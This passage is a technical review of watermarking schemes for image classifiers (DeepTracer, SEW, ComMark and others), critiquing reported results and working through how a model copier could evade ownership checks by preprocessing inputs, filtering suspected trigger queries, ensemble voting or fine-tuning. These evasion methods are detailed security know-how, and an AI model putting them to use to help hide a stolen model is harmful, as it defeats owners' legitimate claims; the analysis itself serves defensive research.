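Finally, the owner extracts a practice copy of the model and keeps only triggers that work on both the original and the copy but fail on an unmarked network. From these, the owner selects the 2,000 for which the copy's output has the highest confidence.

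On CIFAR-10, all of these triggers worked on the watermarked model. That model classified 85.59% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 85.31% for an unmarked one. On an extracted copy, 98.75% of the triggers worked when the original service had returned probabilities, and 74.70% worked when it had returned only labels. Yang and colleagues set the decision threshold at 20%.

### Four tests on the original model

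The preprocessing tests, in the appendix to the extended version, used only the original watermarked models. They covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of clothing.

| Preprocessing | Strengths, mild to severe | Lowest watermark success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Kernel 1 to 19 pixels wide | 70.55 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.2 to 2.0 | 64.15 |
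| Quantisation | 20 bits down to 2 | 99.95 |
| Cropping | 26 by 26 pixels down to 8 by 8 | Below 20 |

Each rate is the worst across the three datasets. Before preprocessing, clean accuracy was 85.59% on CIFAR-10, 50.72% on CIFAR-100 and 91.49% on Fashion-MNIST. Yang and colleagues plot clean accuracy against preprocessing strength but don't report the numbers, and they discuss the loss in the text only for cropping.

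At most one trigger in 2,000 failed at any quantisation setting. This is impressive at two bits, which leaves only four levels per colour channel. Settings of eight bits or more change almost nothing, because ordinary image files already store eight bits per channel.

The noise result is harder to interpret. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the mildest setting, a standard deviation of 0.2, equals the strongest noise in the benchmark by Lukas and colleagues. A standard deviation of 2.0 would hide any picture, so it is surprising that a network could still detect four small photographs. The blur result is similarly hard to interpret, because a 19-pixel kernel is wider than one of the 16-pixel photographs, although the actual blur also depends on $\sigma$.

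One possible explanation is that a network that can no longer distinguish its inputs puts nearly all of them into the same class. DeepTracer's triggers share one label, so nearly all of them would match if that class is their label, and almost none would match otherwise. Neither result would depend on the network recognising the trigger.

Something like this seems to have happened when Yang and colleagues stored the weights of the CIFAR-100 model at reduced precision. With three bits per weight, clean accuracy fell to 1.76%, barely better than guessing among 100 classes, but 84.10% of the triggers still matched. With two bits, accuracy was 1.00% and no trigger matched.

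High success rates under extreme noise or blur are therefore weak evidence that the watermark survived. An owner could check by sending the same distorted triggers to networks without its watermark. On undistorted CIFAR-10 triggers, the average success rate for such networks stayed below 8%, even when they carried a similar composite watermark with different classes or a different label. The rate might be far higher under heavy noise, and an owner using a 20% threshold would then accuse innocent services that add such noise to their inputs.

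### Cropping a four-part trigger

Of the four transformations, only cropping pushed the success rate below 20%. Yang and colleagues discount this because they say clean accuracy "will also seriously decline" at those strengths, making the model unusable. They do not give the crop size or the accuracy at which the success rate falls below 20%. Someone who copied the model would want to know how many triggers still work at the tightest crop that lowers accuracy by no more than five points.

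The position of the crop matters too. The paper credits all four methods to Lukas and colleagues, but their benchmark contains no cropping, so it does not show where the image is cropped or whether the remaining rectangle is enlarged afterwards. The table below gives the percentage of each small photograph's area that remains in a 32-pixel trigger.

| Crop size | Central crop: each photograph | Corner crop: photograph in that corner | Corner crop: its two neighbours | Corner crop: the opposite one |
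|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 66 | 100 | 63 | 39 |
| 20 | 39 | 100 | 25 | 6 |
| 16 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

A central crop preserves the four-part layout at every size. This could explain why the triggers tolerate as much cropping as ordinary pictures do, since both lose the same share of their area. However, the crop keeps only the inner corners of the small photographs, which may contain more background than animal or vehicle. In an ordinary photograph, a central crop usually keeps the middle of the object.

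A corner crop of 16 pixels leaves only one of the four photographs. If the service enlarges it, the network receives a slightly blurred picture of a cat or truck, for example, and would naturally classify it as such. The same crop removes three quarters of an ordinary picture's area, so the copier's service would become much less accurate. A 20-pixel crop keeps 39% of an ordinary picture's area and still leaves the four-photograph layout badly unbalanced. A network's ability to classify the remaining part of an ordinary picture depends partly on whether it was trained on such crops.

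PST's results suggest that a copier could recover much of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the model on cropped pictures. The DeepTracer tests left the model's weights unchanged and did not include rotation, mirroring, JPEG compression or uneven warping. They are therefore stronger evidence that the trigger tolerates several pixel-level changes than that it survives geometric ones.

### Extraction followed by preprocessing

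Someone who has extracted a model can still preprocess every query sent to the copy. DeepTracer is mainly meant to identify extracted copies, so the natural test is to preprocess queries to one, but Yang and colleagues tested preprocessing only on the original model.

Their extraction results indicate how much margin the owner would have. In one set of tests, the copier queried the model with CIFAR-10 images and trained copies with different architectures. The original had a clean accuracy of 85.71%. A copy with the same architecture reached 83.49%, and 83.45% of the triggers worked on it. A DenseNet161 copy was almost as accurate, at 83.30%, but only 42.30% of the triggers worked on it.

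To bring the first copy below the 20% threshold, preprocessing could leave at most 24% of its working triggers intact. For the DenseNet copy it could leave 47%:

$$\frac{20}{83.45}\approx 0.24,\qquad \frac{20}{42.30}\approx 0.47$$

The DenseNet copy lost 2.4 points of accuracy in extraction, so it could lose another 2.6 in preprocessing and stay within the benchmark's five-point limit. This copier needs pictures from the same source as the original training data. With pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the copy was less accurate (81.37%) and 99.85% of the triggers worked.

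Triggers may fail at a different rate on a copied model than on the original. The copy learns the watermark indirectly, so the watermark may be weaker, and a mild crop or blur could then do more damage. The copier also trains the new network from scratch, and can use transformed images in training so that ordinary users lose little accuracy.

In the DeepTracer experiment closest to input preprocessing, the copier adds noise to the pictures used for extraction. The watermark success rate fell to just over 30% in the worst case, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a copier cannot avoid the watermark without ruining the model. The accuracy figures make this experiment hard to trust. The copy's accuracy was 80.09% in a comparable extraction without noise, but 32.42% with noise at a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. At 0.5, 500 times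 as strong, accuracy was higher, at 46.51%. Noise too weak to see can hardly have caused the collapse, so something else in the set-up probably did.

Other extraction-resistant schemes have a similar gap in their testing. *T2S* trains a simulated stolen copy alongside the original model and adjusts the original until the copy learns the watermark. On CIFAR-10, 99.87% of its triggers worked on extracted copies, and they survived a second extraction. The other attacks tested on those copies were pruning and reduced weight precision, neither of which transforms the input.

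*Seeds Don't Lie* (2022) tests extraction followed by blurring. The owner trains a simple statistical classifier to tell extracted copies from innocent models, rather than counting matching labels. In two of four test configurations, a suitable choice of training examples let the owner detect more than 60% of the blurred copies without accusing any innocent model. To catch every copy in those configurations, the owner had to falsely accuse up to 31% of innocent models. Blurring after extraction therefore did not make this watermark useless, but an owner who wanted to avoid false accusations could miss many copies.

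### SEW and the noise upper bound

SEW, short for specificity-enhanced watermarking, is designed to resist an attack by someone who already has the model's weights. The attacker searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign many different pictures to one class, a sign of a hidden trigger. They then add this pattern to correctly labelled pictures and train the model on them until the pattern stops working. The pattern can look very different from the owner's, as long as the model responds to it. Qiu and colleagues call such substitutes approximate keys, and SEW aims to reduce their number.

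They measure the supply of substitutes by adding noise to the trigger. Let $x_t$ be a picture carrying the trigger, $y_t$ its expected label, and $\varepsilon$ random Gaussian noise. The noise upper bound is the size of the largest noise that still leaves the watermark's answer in place:

$$\beta_U=\max\{\|\varepsilon\|_p : F(x_t+\varepsilon)=y_t\}$$

Nobody can check every possible noise pattern, so the researchers estimate a standard deviation instead. Starting from $\sigma=0$, they repeatedly update it according to how far the expected label is ahead of its closest rival:

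$$\sigma\leftarrow\sigma+\eta\Big[f(x_t+\varepsilon_\sigma)_{y_t}-\max_{j\ne y_t}f(x_t+\varepsilon_\sigma)_j\Big]$$

Here $f$ gives the network's probability for each label and $\eta$ is the step size. The lead shrinks as the noise grows, and the process settles where the two labels are equally likely. The result is averaged over the triggers, so it is the typical noise level at which a trigger fails, not a strict maximum. Some triggers fail with less noise and others with more. A lower value means a more specific watermark.

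To lower it, the owner trains the model on two sets of 100 marked pictures each. Pictures in the first set carry a patch of 6 by 6 random pixels and are all labelled with the watermark's answer. Pictures in the second set carry a noisy version of the patch and keep their true labels, which teaches the model to ignore a patch that is only nearly correct.

The noise in the second set can be too weak or too strong. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the two sets were so alike that only 53% of the genuine triggers worked. With 1.0, all of them worked, but the breaking point stayed at 0.2134. SEW sets the noise level automatically, using the breaking point of ordinary pictures, which it measures every 100 training steps.

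| Dataset and network | Breaking point before SEW | After SEW | Clean accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.3569 | 0.0364 | 93.03 | 92.79 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 0.3372 | 0.0342 | 75.51 | 75.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet, EfficientNet-B3 | 0.1354 | 0.0381 | 53.68 | 53.57 |

All the original triggers still worked in every case. SEW also greatly improved protection against reconstruction on CIFAR-10. Dehydra, a watermark-removal attack, left 2.67% of the triggers working on the ordinary patch model and 98.67% on the SEW model. Two other reconstruction attacks left 8% or less working without SEW and about 98% with it.

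But a low breaking point is not enough by itself. ISSBA, whose invisible trigger differs from picture to picture, had a breaking point of 0.0371, nearly the same as SEW's, but kept only 4.33% of its triggers after Dehydra. Another scheme kept 88.67% with a higher breaking point of 0.1138. The before-and-after comparison for SEW is better evidence because it changes only the training and keeps the same patch.

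### What SEW gives the copier

Qiu and colleagues also measured the breaking point of ordinary pictures on CIFAR-10, which was 0.0668 before SEW and 0.0653 after. Compared with an ordinary picture, the plain patch therefore withstood about five times as much noise, and the SEW patch little more than half as much. They consider this reversal desirable because an attacker looking for the trigger will now find natural features of the classes more easily. It also helps a copier who preprocesses inputs, because the triggers should now fail before ordinary pictures do.

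The researchers recognise this risk, call specificity "a double-edged sword", and test it with noisy queries. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0 to 0.05, the watermark success rate fell from 100% to 15%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.97% to 62.56%. They conclude that noise inevitably damages the model and that SEW is a reasonable balance.

The test supports them for noise alone. No copier would accept losing 30 points of accuracy. If accuracy and the share of working triggers both fell linearly as noise increased, noise that lowered accuracy by five points would still leave about 86% of the triggers working, although the real relationships are probably not linear. Even the 15% is ambiguous, since it is below Guo and colleagues' 20% threshold for patches but above the 7.2% that Lukas and colleagues measured for theirs.

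The copier can improve on this by fine-tuning the model on noisy pictures, as PST does with warped ones. Ordinary accuracy would probably recover, but the triggers might not. SEW withstood ordinary fine-tuning until clean accuracy fell unacceptably, but Qiu and colleagues did not combine fine-tuning with noisy queries.

They also did not test blur, JPEG, cropping or rotation, so SEW's vulnerability to those is an inference. The case for blur is fairly strong. Suppose that the values in the random patch are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.289. A 3 by 3 mean filter then changes a pixel inside the patch by a typical (root-mean-square) amount of

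$$0.289\times\sqrt{1-\tfrac19}\approx 0.27$$

This is below the old breaking point of 0.3569 but more than seven times the new one. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the same filter changes most of an ordinary picture far less. The margin is smaller for three-bit quantisation, whose typical error is $0.125/\sqrt{12}\approx 0.036$, almost exactly the trigger's new breaking point and well below that of ordinary pictures.

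These comparisons treat every change as Gaussian noise, but a network may react differently to blur of the same size. The effect of geometric changes is even harder to predict, because SEW's training never moves the patch. PST reduced the figure for ordinary patches to 9% on CIFAR-10, and nothing in SEW's design would obviously raise it.

The experiment that would settle this is easy to run because the code is public. It would test the same model before and after SEW on inputs preprocessed with a mean filter, three-bit quantisation, JPEG and PST, with and without fine-tuning on the transformed pictures. The main measurement would be the watermark success rate at the preprocessing strength that lowers clean accuracy by five points.

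### Can a trigger be both tolerant and specific?

Watermark augmentation labels a noisy trigger with the watermark's answer, while SEW labels it with its true class. No model can give both labels to the same picture, so the owner has to choose one for any given change. SEW's setting $\lambda$ multiplies the noise in the second set of pictures. Raising it makes the trigger more tolerant of changes and somewhat less specific.

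DeepTracer's tolerance can help an attacker. Its model responds to new composites of the right four classes, so an attacker who knows the classes and their layout can make working triggers. Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew both and fine-tuned an extracted copy on such composites with random labels. The watermark success rate fell to 27.10%. It stayed above 40% when the attacker knew only the layout.

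An ownership test with a 20% threshold would still identify both copies as stolen. But preprocessing would have to disable only a little over a quarter of the remaining triggers for the first copy to escape detection. The attacker in this experiment knows a great deal, and when Yang and colleagues tried to infer the four classes from the stolen model with three different datasets, they never recovered all four.

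The conflict may be less severe for geometric changes than for noise. A 6 by 6 colour patch has 108 values, and tolerating noise means accepting changes to all of them at once, which allows an enormous number of substitutes. By Qiu and colleagues' measure, lowering the breaking point on CIFAR-10 shrinks the volume of possible substitutes by a factor of about $10^{107}$. An affine transformation has only six adjustable numbers, so a model that accepts the exact patch in many positions and at many angles accepts a much smaller family of patterns. An attacker would still have to find the patch itself.

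An owner could therefore train on shifted and rotated patches with the watermark's label, and on noisy patches with their true labels. The two kinds of training could interfere, because moving a patch by a fraction of a pixel blends neighbouring values, and the model may have trouble distinguishing the result from a noisy patch. Neither group tried this combination. It would need testing against both PST and Dehydra, because success against one is only weak evidence of success against the other.

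## Screening queries for suspected ownership tests

PST, relighting and added noise change every picture that customers send, which reduces accuracy for all of them. A copier can instead filter the queries. Pictures that look ordinary go to the network unchanged, while the copier alters, refuses or returns some other answer to any that look like ownership queries. This can work even if triggers are no more fragile than ordinary pictures, as long as the filter can distinguish between them.

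### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a copied ten-class model has a clean accuracy of 92% and receives 10,000 ordinary pictures a day. Preprocessing that lowers accuracy to 82% causes 1,000 extra errors a day, spread across all customers. A filter that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary pictures and gives them random labels affects only 200. The model would have classified 184 of those correctly, and a random label is right for about 20, so the filter causes about 164 extra errors. The other 9,800 pictures get the same answers they would have had without the filter, but the service is nearly useless for the flagged ones. The same customers may also be flagged repeatedly, for example because they photograph unusual objects.

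In general, let $w$ be the share of ordinary pictures wrongly flagged, $d$ the share of triggers caught, $r$ the accuracy on flagged ordinary pictures, and $s$ the chance that a caught trigger still gets its expected answer. If all triggers worked beforehand,

$$\text{accuracy lost}=w\,(A-r),\qquad S=(1-d)+d\,s$$

With random labels, $r$ and $s$ are both 0.1, so the filter, like preprocessing, must stop more than eight triggers in nine to get below a 20% threshold. It can flag at most 6% of ordinary pictures to stay within the five-point limit. If the service instead warps flagged pictures, and this lowers accuracy on them by ten points, it can flag half of all ordinary pictures and stay within the same limit.

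Most flagged pictures will be false positives because ownership queries are rare. These errors matter little to the copier, who never has to prove that a particular query came from the owner.

### Voting, detecting and rebuilding

Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, proposed two early attacks of this kind, both aimed at Adi's abstract pictures. In the first, which uses no filter, the copier steals models for the same task from several owners, sends each query to all of them and returns the most common answer, choosing at random if there is a tie. The models give the same answer on ordinary pictures, but only one has learned any given trigger.

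Hitaj and Mancini used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to test whether voting among networks could evade verification. Each of their seven networks had its own ten triggers and was more than 99% accurate. When all seven voted, an owner could verify at most 25.5% of the triggers on average, and with three networks the figure was 34%.

At these rates, a test with ten triggers fails, because an innocent model that matches each trigger with probability 10% matches three or more 7% of the time. A test with 100 triggers would still work, because fewer than one innocent model in 50,000 would match 25 or more. For ImageNet, Hitaj and Mancini expect about 15% of triggers to survive a vote of seven, far above the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes. The ensemble therefore hides the watermark only from an owner who uses few triggers or insists on a high threshold.

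The second attack needs only one stolen model. The copier removes the model's output layer, uses the remaining layers to turn pictures into lists of features, and trains a small three-layer network to separate ordinary photographs from abstract images. Each pass through the training data took less than two seconds on a laptop. When this detector flags a query, the service returns a random class, since a refusal might make the owner suspicious.

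The detectors were 93% to 96% accurate, depending on which ImageNet network supplied the features. Hitaj and Mancini conclude that fewer than 10% of triggers would get past them, but a single accuracy figure combines missed triggers with false alarms. On a balanced test set, the best result, 95.81% with ResNet50, means that the two error rates add up to 8.4%. If they were equal, about four triggers in 100 would go undetected. That is low enough to evade a 20% threshold, but on ImageNet even four matches are strong evidence of copying. The false alarms would also lower the accuracy of a model that scores 75% by about three points.

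This detector also had examples of the kind of trigger it was meant to detect. Query modification, which Namba and Sakuma introduced in 2019, needs no sample triggers. Like the benchmark's reconstruction attack, it relies on an autoencoder reconstructing unusual images poorly, but it alters only queries that differ greatly from their reconstructions. Namba and Sakuma's own watermark, exponential weighting, avoids unusual images by drawing its triggers from the same distribution as the training data.

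### What counted as evasion in the test of eleven schemes

Lee and colleagues developed the autoencoder approach into a common test. They trained one autoencoder for each class, using half of the test set. When a query arrives, the stolen network classifies it, and the autoencoder for that class rebuilds it. The filter then measures the difference between the original and rebuilt pictures in three ways and treats the query as ordinary only if all three differences are small. The researchers set the cut-offs so that the filter would flag at most 0.1% of the pictures used to train the autoencoders.

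They ran the filter on equal numbers of triggers and ordinary pictures, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A model counted as vulnerable to evasion if the filter sorted at least 85% of the pictures correctly. Of the 55 models, 38 met this threshold, including at least one for each of the eleven schemes. The table gives the filter's accuracy, in per cent, for seven of them. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign pictures.

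| Trigger | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 98.3 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 79.6 | 89.2 |
| Noise | 98.4 | 97.8 | 99.6 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| Unrelated | 98.3 | 97.9 | 49.7 | 39.4 | 86.7 |
| Adi | 99.5 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 | 81.0 |
| Frontier stitching | 99.5 | 97.5 | 100 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| BlindMark | 94.8 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| Exponential weighting | 62.5 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 55.5 | 82.0 |

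The claim that all eleven schemes are vulnerable is weaker than it sounds, because exponential weighting fails on one dataset by half a percentage point, and Lee and colleagues themselves call it the only scheme robust to evasion.

They also did not report how many triggers still worked once the filter was running. An accuracy of 85% with no false alarms would mean that the filter had caught 70% of the triggers. If the service gave those random labels on a ten-class task, the owner would see a success rate of

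$$0.30+0.70\times 0.1=37\%$$

This rate is below the 80% the researchers require for a successful ownership claim after their other attacks, but well above a 20% threshold. On CIFAR-10, the reported accuracy guarantees a rate below 20% for only four schemes: Content, Noise, frontier stitching and a query-based form of DeepSigns.

The filter can also flag many ordinary pictures by mistake, which the accuracy figures don't show directly. For the Unrelated watermark on Tiny ImageNet, it was right only 39.4% of the time, so it must have flagged at least 21% of ordinary pictures, even if it missed every trigger. Some autoencoders on that dataset had only about 25 training pictures each, so they probably rebuilt new ones poorly. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% on pictures the autoencoder has already seen is therefore a poor guide to the rate for customers.

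BlindMark's designers found that it resisted evasion, but Lee and colleagues attribute this result to testing with a naive attack. Their own filter reached at least 85% accuracy on four of the five datasets.

One recommended defense is to take triggers from the same distribution as ordinary data, which makes screening harder but does not otherwise strengthen the watermark. After ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, only 1% of the exponential-weighting triggers still worked, compared with 99% of the Unrelated triggers.

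### Filters trained on the owner's method

A copier who knows how the owner makes triggers can screen for them more effectively than by looking for anything unusual. In *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack* (ICASSP 2023), Li, Wang and Zhu argue that owners often cannot keep this method secret, because an outside judge needs to know it to check that the triggers are genuine, so anyone else can learn it too. The copier runs the generator to make sample triggers, collects the same number of ordinary queries from the service, and trains a classifier to separate them. This filter encloses, or "encapsulates", the stolen network and changes the answer whenever it detects a trigger.

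To compare schemes, the researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a filter rates a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary query. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Their score is

$$\text{CAS}=2\,\big(1-\max_f \text{AUC}(f)\big)$$

where the maximum covers all possible filters $f$. A scheme whose triggers no filter can recognise scores 1, and a scheme scores 0.1 if the best filter has an AUC of 0.95. Nobody can try every filter, so any measured score is an upper limit. Li and colleagues tried four simple classifiers on noise, stamps, invisible marks and pictures with out-of-range pixel values. More complex classifiers and more sample triggers both lowered the scores, so a determined copier should do better than these tests suggest.

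Their countermeasure uses ordinary training pictures as triggers. To prevent false ownership claims, the scheme calculates the labels from the pictures and a secret key. A hash function, which turns any file into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse, gives each picture a code $c_n$. The label of picture $n$ is

$$l_n=L(b_n\,\Vert\,c_n),\qquad b_n=h(b_{n-1}\,\Vert\,c_{n-1})$$

where $\Vert$ joins two codes, $h$ is another hash function, $L$ converts the result into a class, and the chain starts from the owner's key. Each label depends on the key and on all the earlier pictures. The owner also combines the codes into a single one and records it publicly with a date. The chance of a successful false claim then falls exponentially with the number of triggers, provided the threshold is higher than the rate of lucky guesses.

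The false labels did little harm to clean accuracy, which was 92.49% with 100 triggers on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.40% to 92.47% for the other four schemes. None of the tested filters could separate the triggers from ordinary queries.

Those filters used only the image, but a copier can also use the network's label for it. A photograph of a cat is suspicious if the network labels it a truck. The autoencoder test suggests that the label matters. Exponential weighting uses triggers from the ordinary distribution, yet the filter was 78% accurate on CIFAR-10, probably because it chose an autoencoder according to the network's label. The voting attack could exploit the same mismatch between image and label. The other models have no common label for an abstract image, but they should agree on a photograph of a cat and outvote the watermarked model.

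### Hard pictures with correct labels

Giving triggers their true labels removes the mismatch between picture and label. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) proposes triggers that are correctly labelled but difficult to classify. The method uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing random noise. It adjusts the initial noise, the intermediate steps and the finished picture to produce pictures that clearly belong to one class but that a classifier gets wrong. The owner then trains the network to classify these pictures correctly.

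A better innocent model might also classify the trigger pictures correctly, as can happen with frontier stitching. The owner therefore keeps a second set of equally difficult pictures that the watermarked network still gets wrong, and subtracts the suspect model's accuracy on those from its accuracy on the triggers. A generally strong model does well on both sets, so it scores near zero. Unmarked networks scored between −1% and 0.2%.

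Zhu and colleagues tested screening with isolation forests, which detect outliers by repeatedly picking a feature at random and splitting the data at a random value. Outliers usually take fewer splits to separate from the rest of the data than other points do. The researchers built one forest per class from a tenth of the training data, using features from the early layers of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

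Each cell below gives the watermark score after filtering (in per cent), followed by the loss of clean accuracy (in percentage points). For the three rival schemes, the score is the watermark success rate. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia | 79 / 5.0 | 17 / 7.4 | 61 / 5.2 |
| MAB | 75 / 4.9 | 63 / 6.6 | 36 / 4.0 |
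| MEAD | 34 / 4.8 | 38 / 6.5 | 1 / 3.2 |
| Zhu | 92 / 5.2 | 94 / 8.0 | 93 / 4.8 |

If the service got every flagged picture wrong, the losses in the last row would mean it falsely flagged about 6%, 10% and 5% of ordinary pictures. The triggers fared about as well as ordinary pictures, which is the best an owner can hope for from triggers meant to look ordinary.

MAB's triggers are unaltered photographs with random labels. The filter disabled between a quarter and two thirds of them, far above its false alarm rate. If the service chose the forest according to the network's output, the wrong labels would explain this, as they would for exponential weighting. Correct labels therefore seem to give an owner protection that natural-looking images alone do not.

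Even so, this filter rarely helps someone who has copied a model. Most of the competing watermarks stay above a 20% threshold, and every model loses more than five points of accuracy on CIFAR-100.

### The ComMark and DeepTracer tests

The designers of ComMark, whose trigger is mild JPEG-style compression, also used isolation forests, along with a second general-purpose method. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's $k$ nearest neighbours, $N_k(x)$:

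$$\text{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the local density. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher value means the point lies in a sparse area while its neighbours do not.

The results in the table are percentages, except for lost accuracy, which is in percentage points. The last column gives the highest detection rate among six rival schemes. VGGFace is a set of face photographs.

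| Dataset and detector | False alarms | Accuracy lost | ComMark triggers caught | Most-detected rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, outlier factor | 14.7 | 13.7 | 0 | MEAD, 29.2 |
| GTSRB, isolation forest | 13.5 | 12.3 | 0 | MAB, 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10, outlier factor | 10.2 | 8.1 | 0 | Noise, 10.3 |
| CIFAR-10, isolation forest | 13.4 | 10.6 | 0 | MAB, 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100, outlier factor | 7.6 | 5.2 | 0 | MAB, 9.8 |
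| CIFAR-100, isolation forest | 12.3 | 9.0 | 0 | MAB, 14.4 |
| VGGFace, outlier factor | 18.8 | 7.0 | 0 | MEAD, 46.0 |
| VGGFace, isolation forest | 20.7 | 7.5 | 0 | MEAD, 36.0 |

No copier would use these filters, because they flagged between 8% and 21% of ordinary pictures, reduced accuracy by more than five points in every case, and caught less than half of each scheme's triggers. The accuracy loss on VGGFace is small relative to its false alarms because the network would have misclassified many of the flagged faces anyway.

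The detectors that flagged none of ComMark's triggers also missed every one of Adi's abstract pictures on all four datasets, even though anyone could tell those pictures from a photograph of a car or a face. Flagging 10% of all queries at random would have caught more of them. The zeros are therefore weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that ComMark's triggers are covert.

The zeros are also odd because ComMark's triggers are nearly identical to ordinary pictures, so a filter that flags 10% of ordinary pictures should flag roughly 10% of the triggers too. It did flag about that share of MAB's unaltered photographs on CIFAR-10. A rate of exactly zero in all eight tests suggests that something about the set-up favoured the triggers. The paper also describes isolation forests backwards, with anomalous points harder to isolate rather than easier. This may be only a wording error,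 but if the code makes the same mistake, it could explain half of the zeros.

DeepTracer likewise presents its watermark as robust to detection. Its triggers, grids of four shrunken photographs, resemble MEAD's composites of two classes. In the ComMark tests, the detectors caught none of the MEAD triggers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 but up to 46% on faces, so a watermark that escapes detection on one dataset may not escape it on another.

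### Would a purpose-built filter fail too?

Four kinds of trigger appear in both the ComMark tests and the autoencoder tests on CIFAR-10. Converting the ComMark results to percentage accuracy on equal numbers of triggers and ordinary pictures allows a rough comparison.

| Trigger | Outlier factor | Isolation forest | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 49.9 | 49.4 | 98.6 |
| Noise | 50.0 | 50.0 | 99.6 |
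| Adi | 44.9 | 43.3 | 67.5 |
| BlindMark | 44.9 | 43.3 | 89.4 |

The general-purpose detectors did no better than guessing on triggers that Lee and colleagues detected almost perfectly, using autoencoders that had also never seen a trigger. The two studies used different networks and exact triggers, but that can hardly explain gaps of up to 50 points. Hitaj and Mancini trained a detector on examples of abstract pictures and reached at least 93% accuracy on ImageNet networks. The failure of a weak detector is therefore poor evidence that a better one would fail.

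There is also a general reason to expect better filters to work against ComMark and DeepTracer. Networks watermarked with these schemes respond to triggers that were not in the training data, so they must have learned some feature that distinguishes triggers from ordinary pictures. A copier who knows the scheme can make any number of imitation triggers and use them to train a filter on the stolen network's features.

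For DeepTracer, the copier could look for a sudden change along the middle row and column of the picture, where the four photographs meet. ComMark's compression leaves a numerical trace. If a quantisation table has an entry of 12, the corresponding coefficient in every block of a trigger is close to a multiple of 12. In an untouched picture whose coefficients vary widely, only about one in six would fall within one unit of a multiple of 12.

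The owner can respond by rescaling each trigger slightly before sending it, which breaks up the 8 by 8 blocks. This should do the watermark little harm, since 99.99% of ComMark's triggers still worked after scaling on CIFAR-10. The copier could then train the filter on rescaled triggers. False alarms might limit this approach, because a filter that learned to recognise compression in general would also flag many of the JPEG files that customers upload.

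Zhu's triggers have correct labels and ordinary content, but a diffusion model made them. A copier could generate similar pictures and train a filter to tell them from photographs. Isolation forests on early CLIP features are a weak test of whether such a filter would work. The filter would also flag customers who upload AI-generated pictures, so it would be less practical for a service with many of them.

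Memorised photographs, such as MAB's triggers or those of the capsulation countermeasure, are the hardest triggers to recognise for a filter that checks only the picture, because they share no common feature. A filter that also checks the answer may detect them by their false labels. A copier who cannot detect such triggers may still be able to disable them by preprocessing every query.
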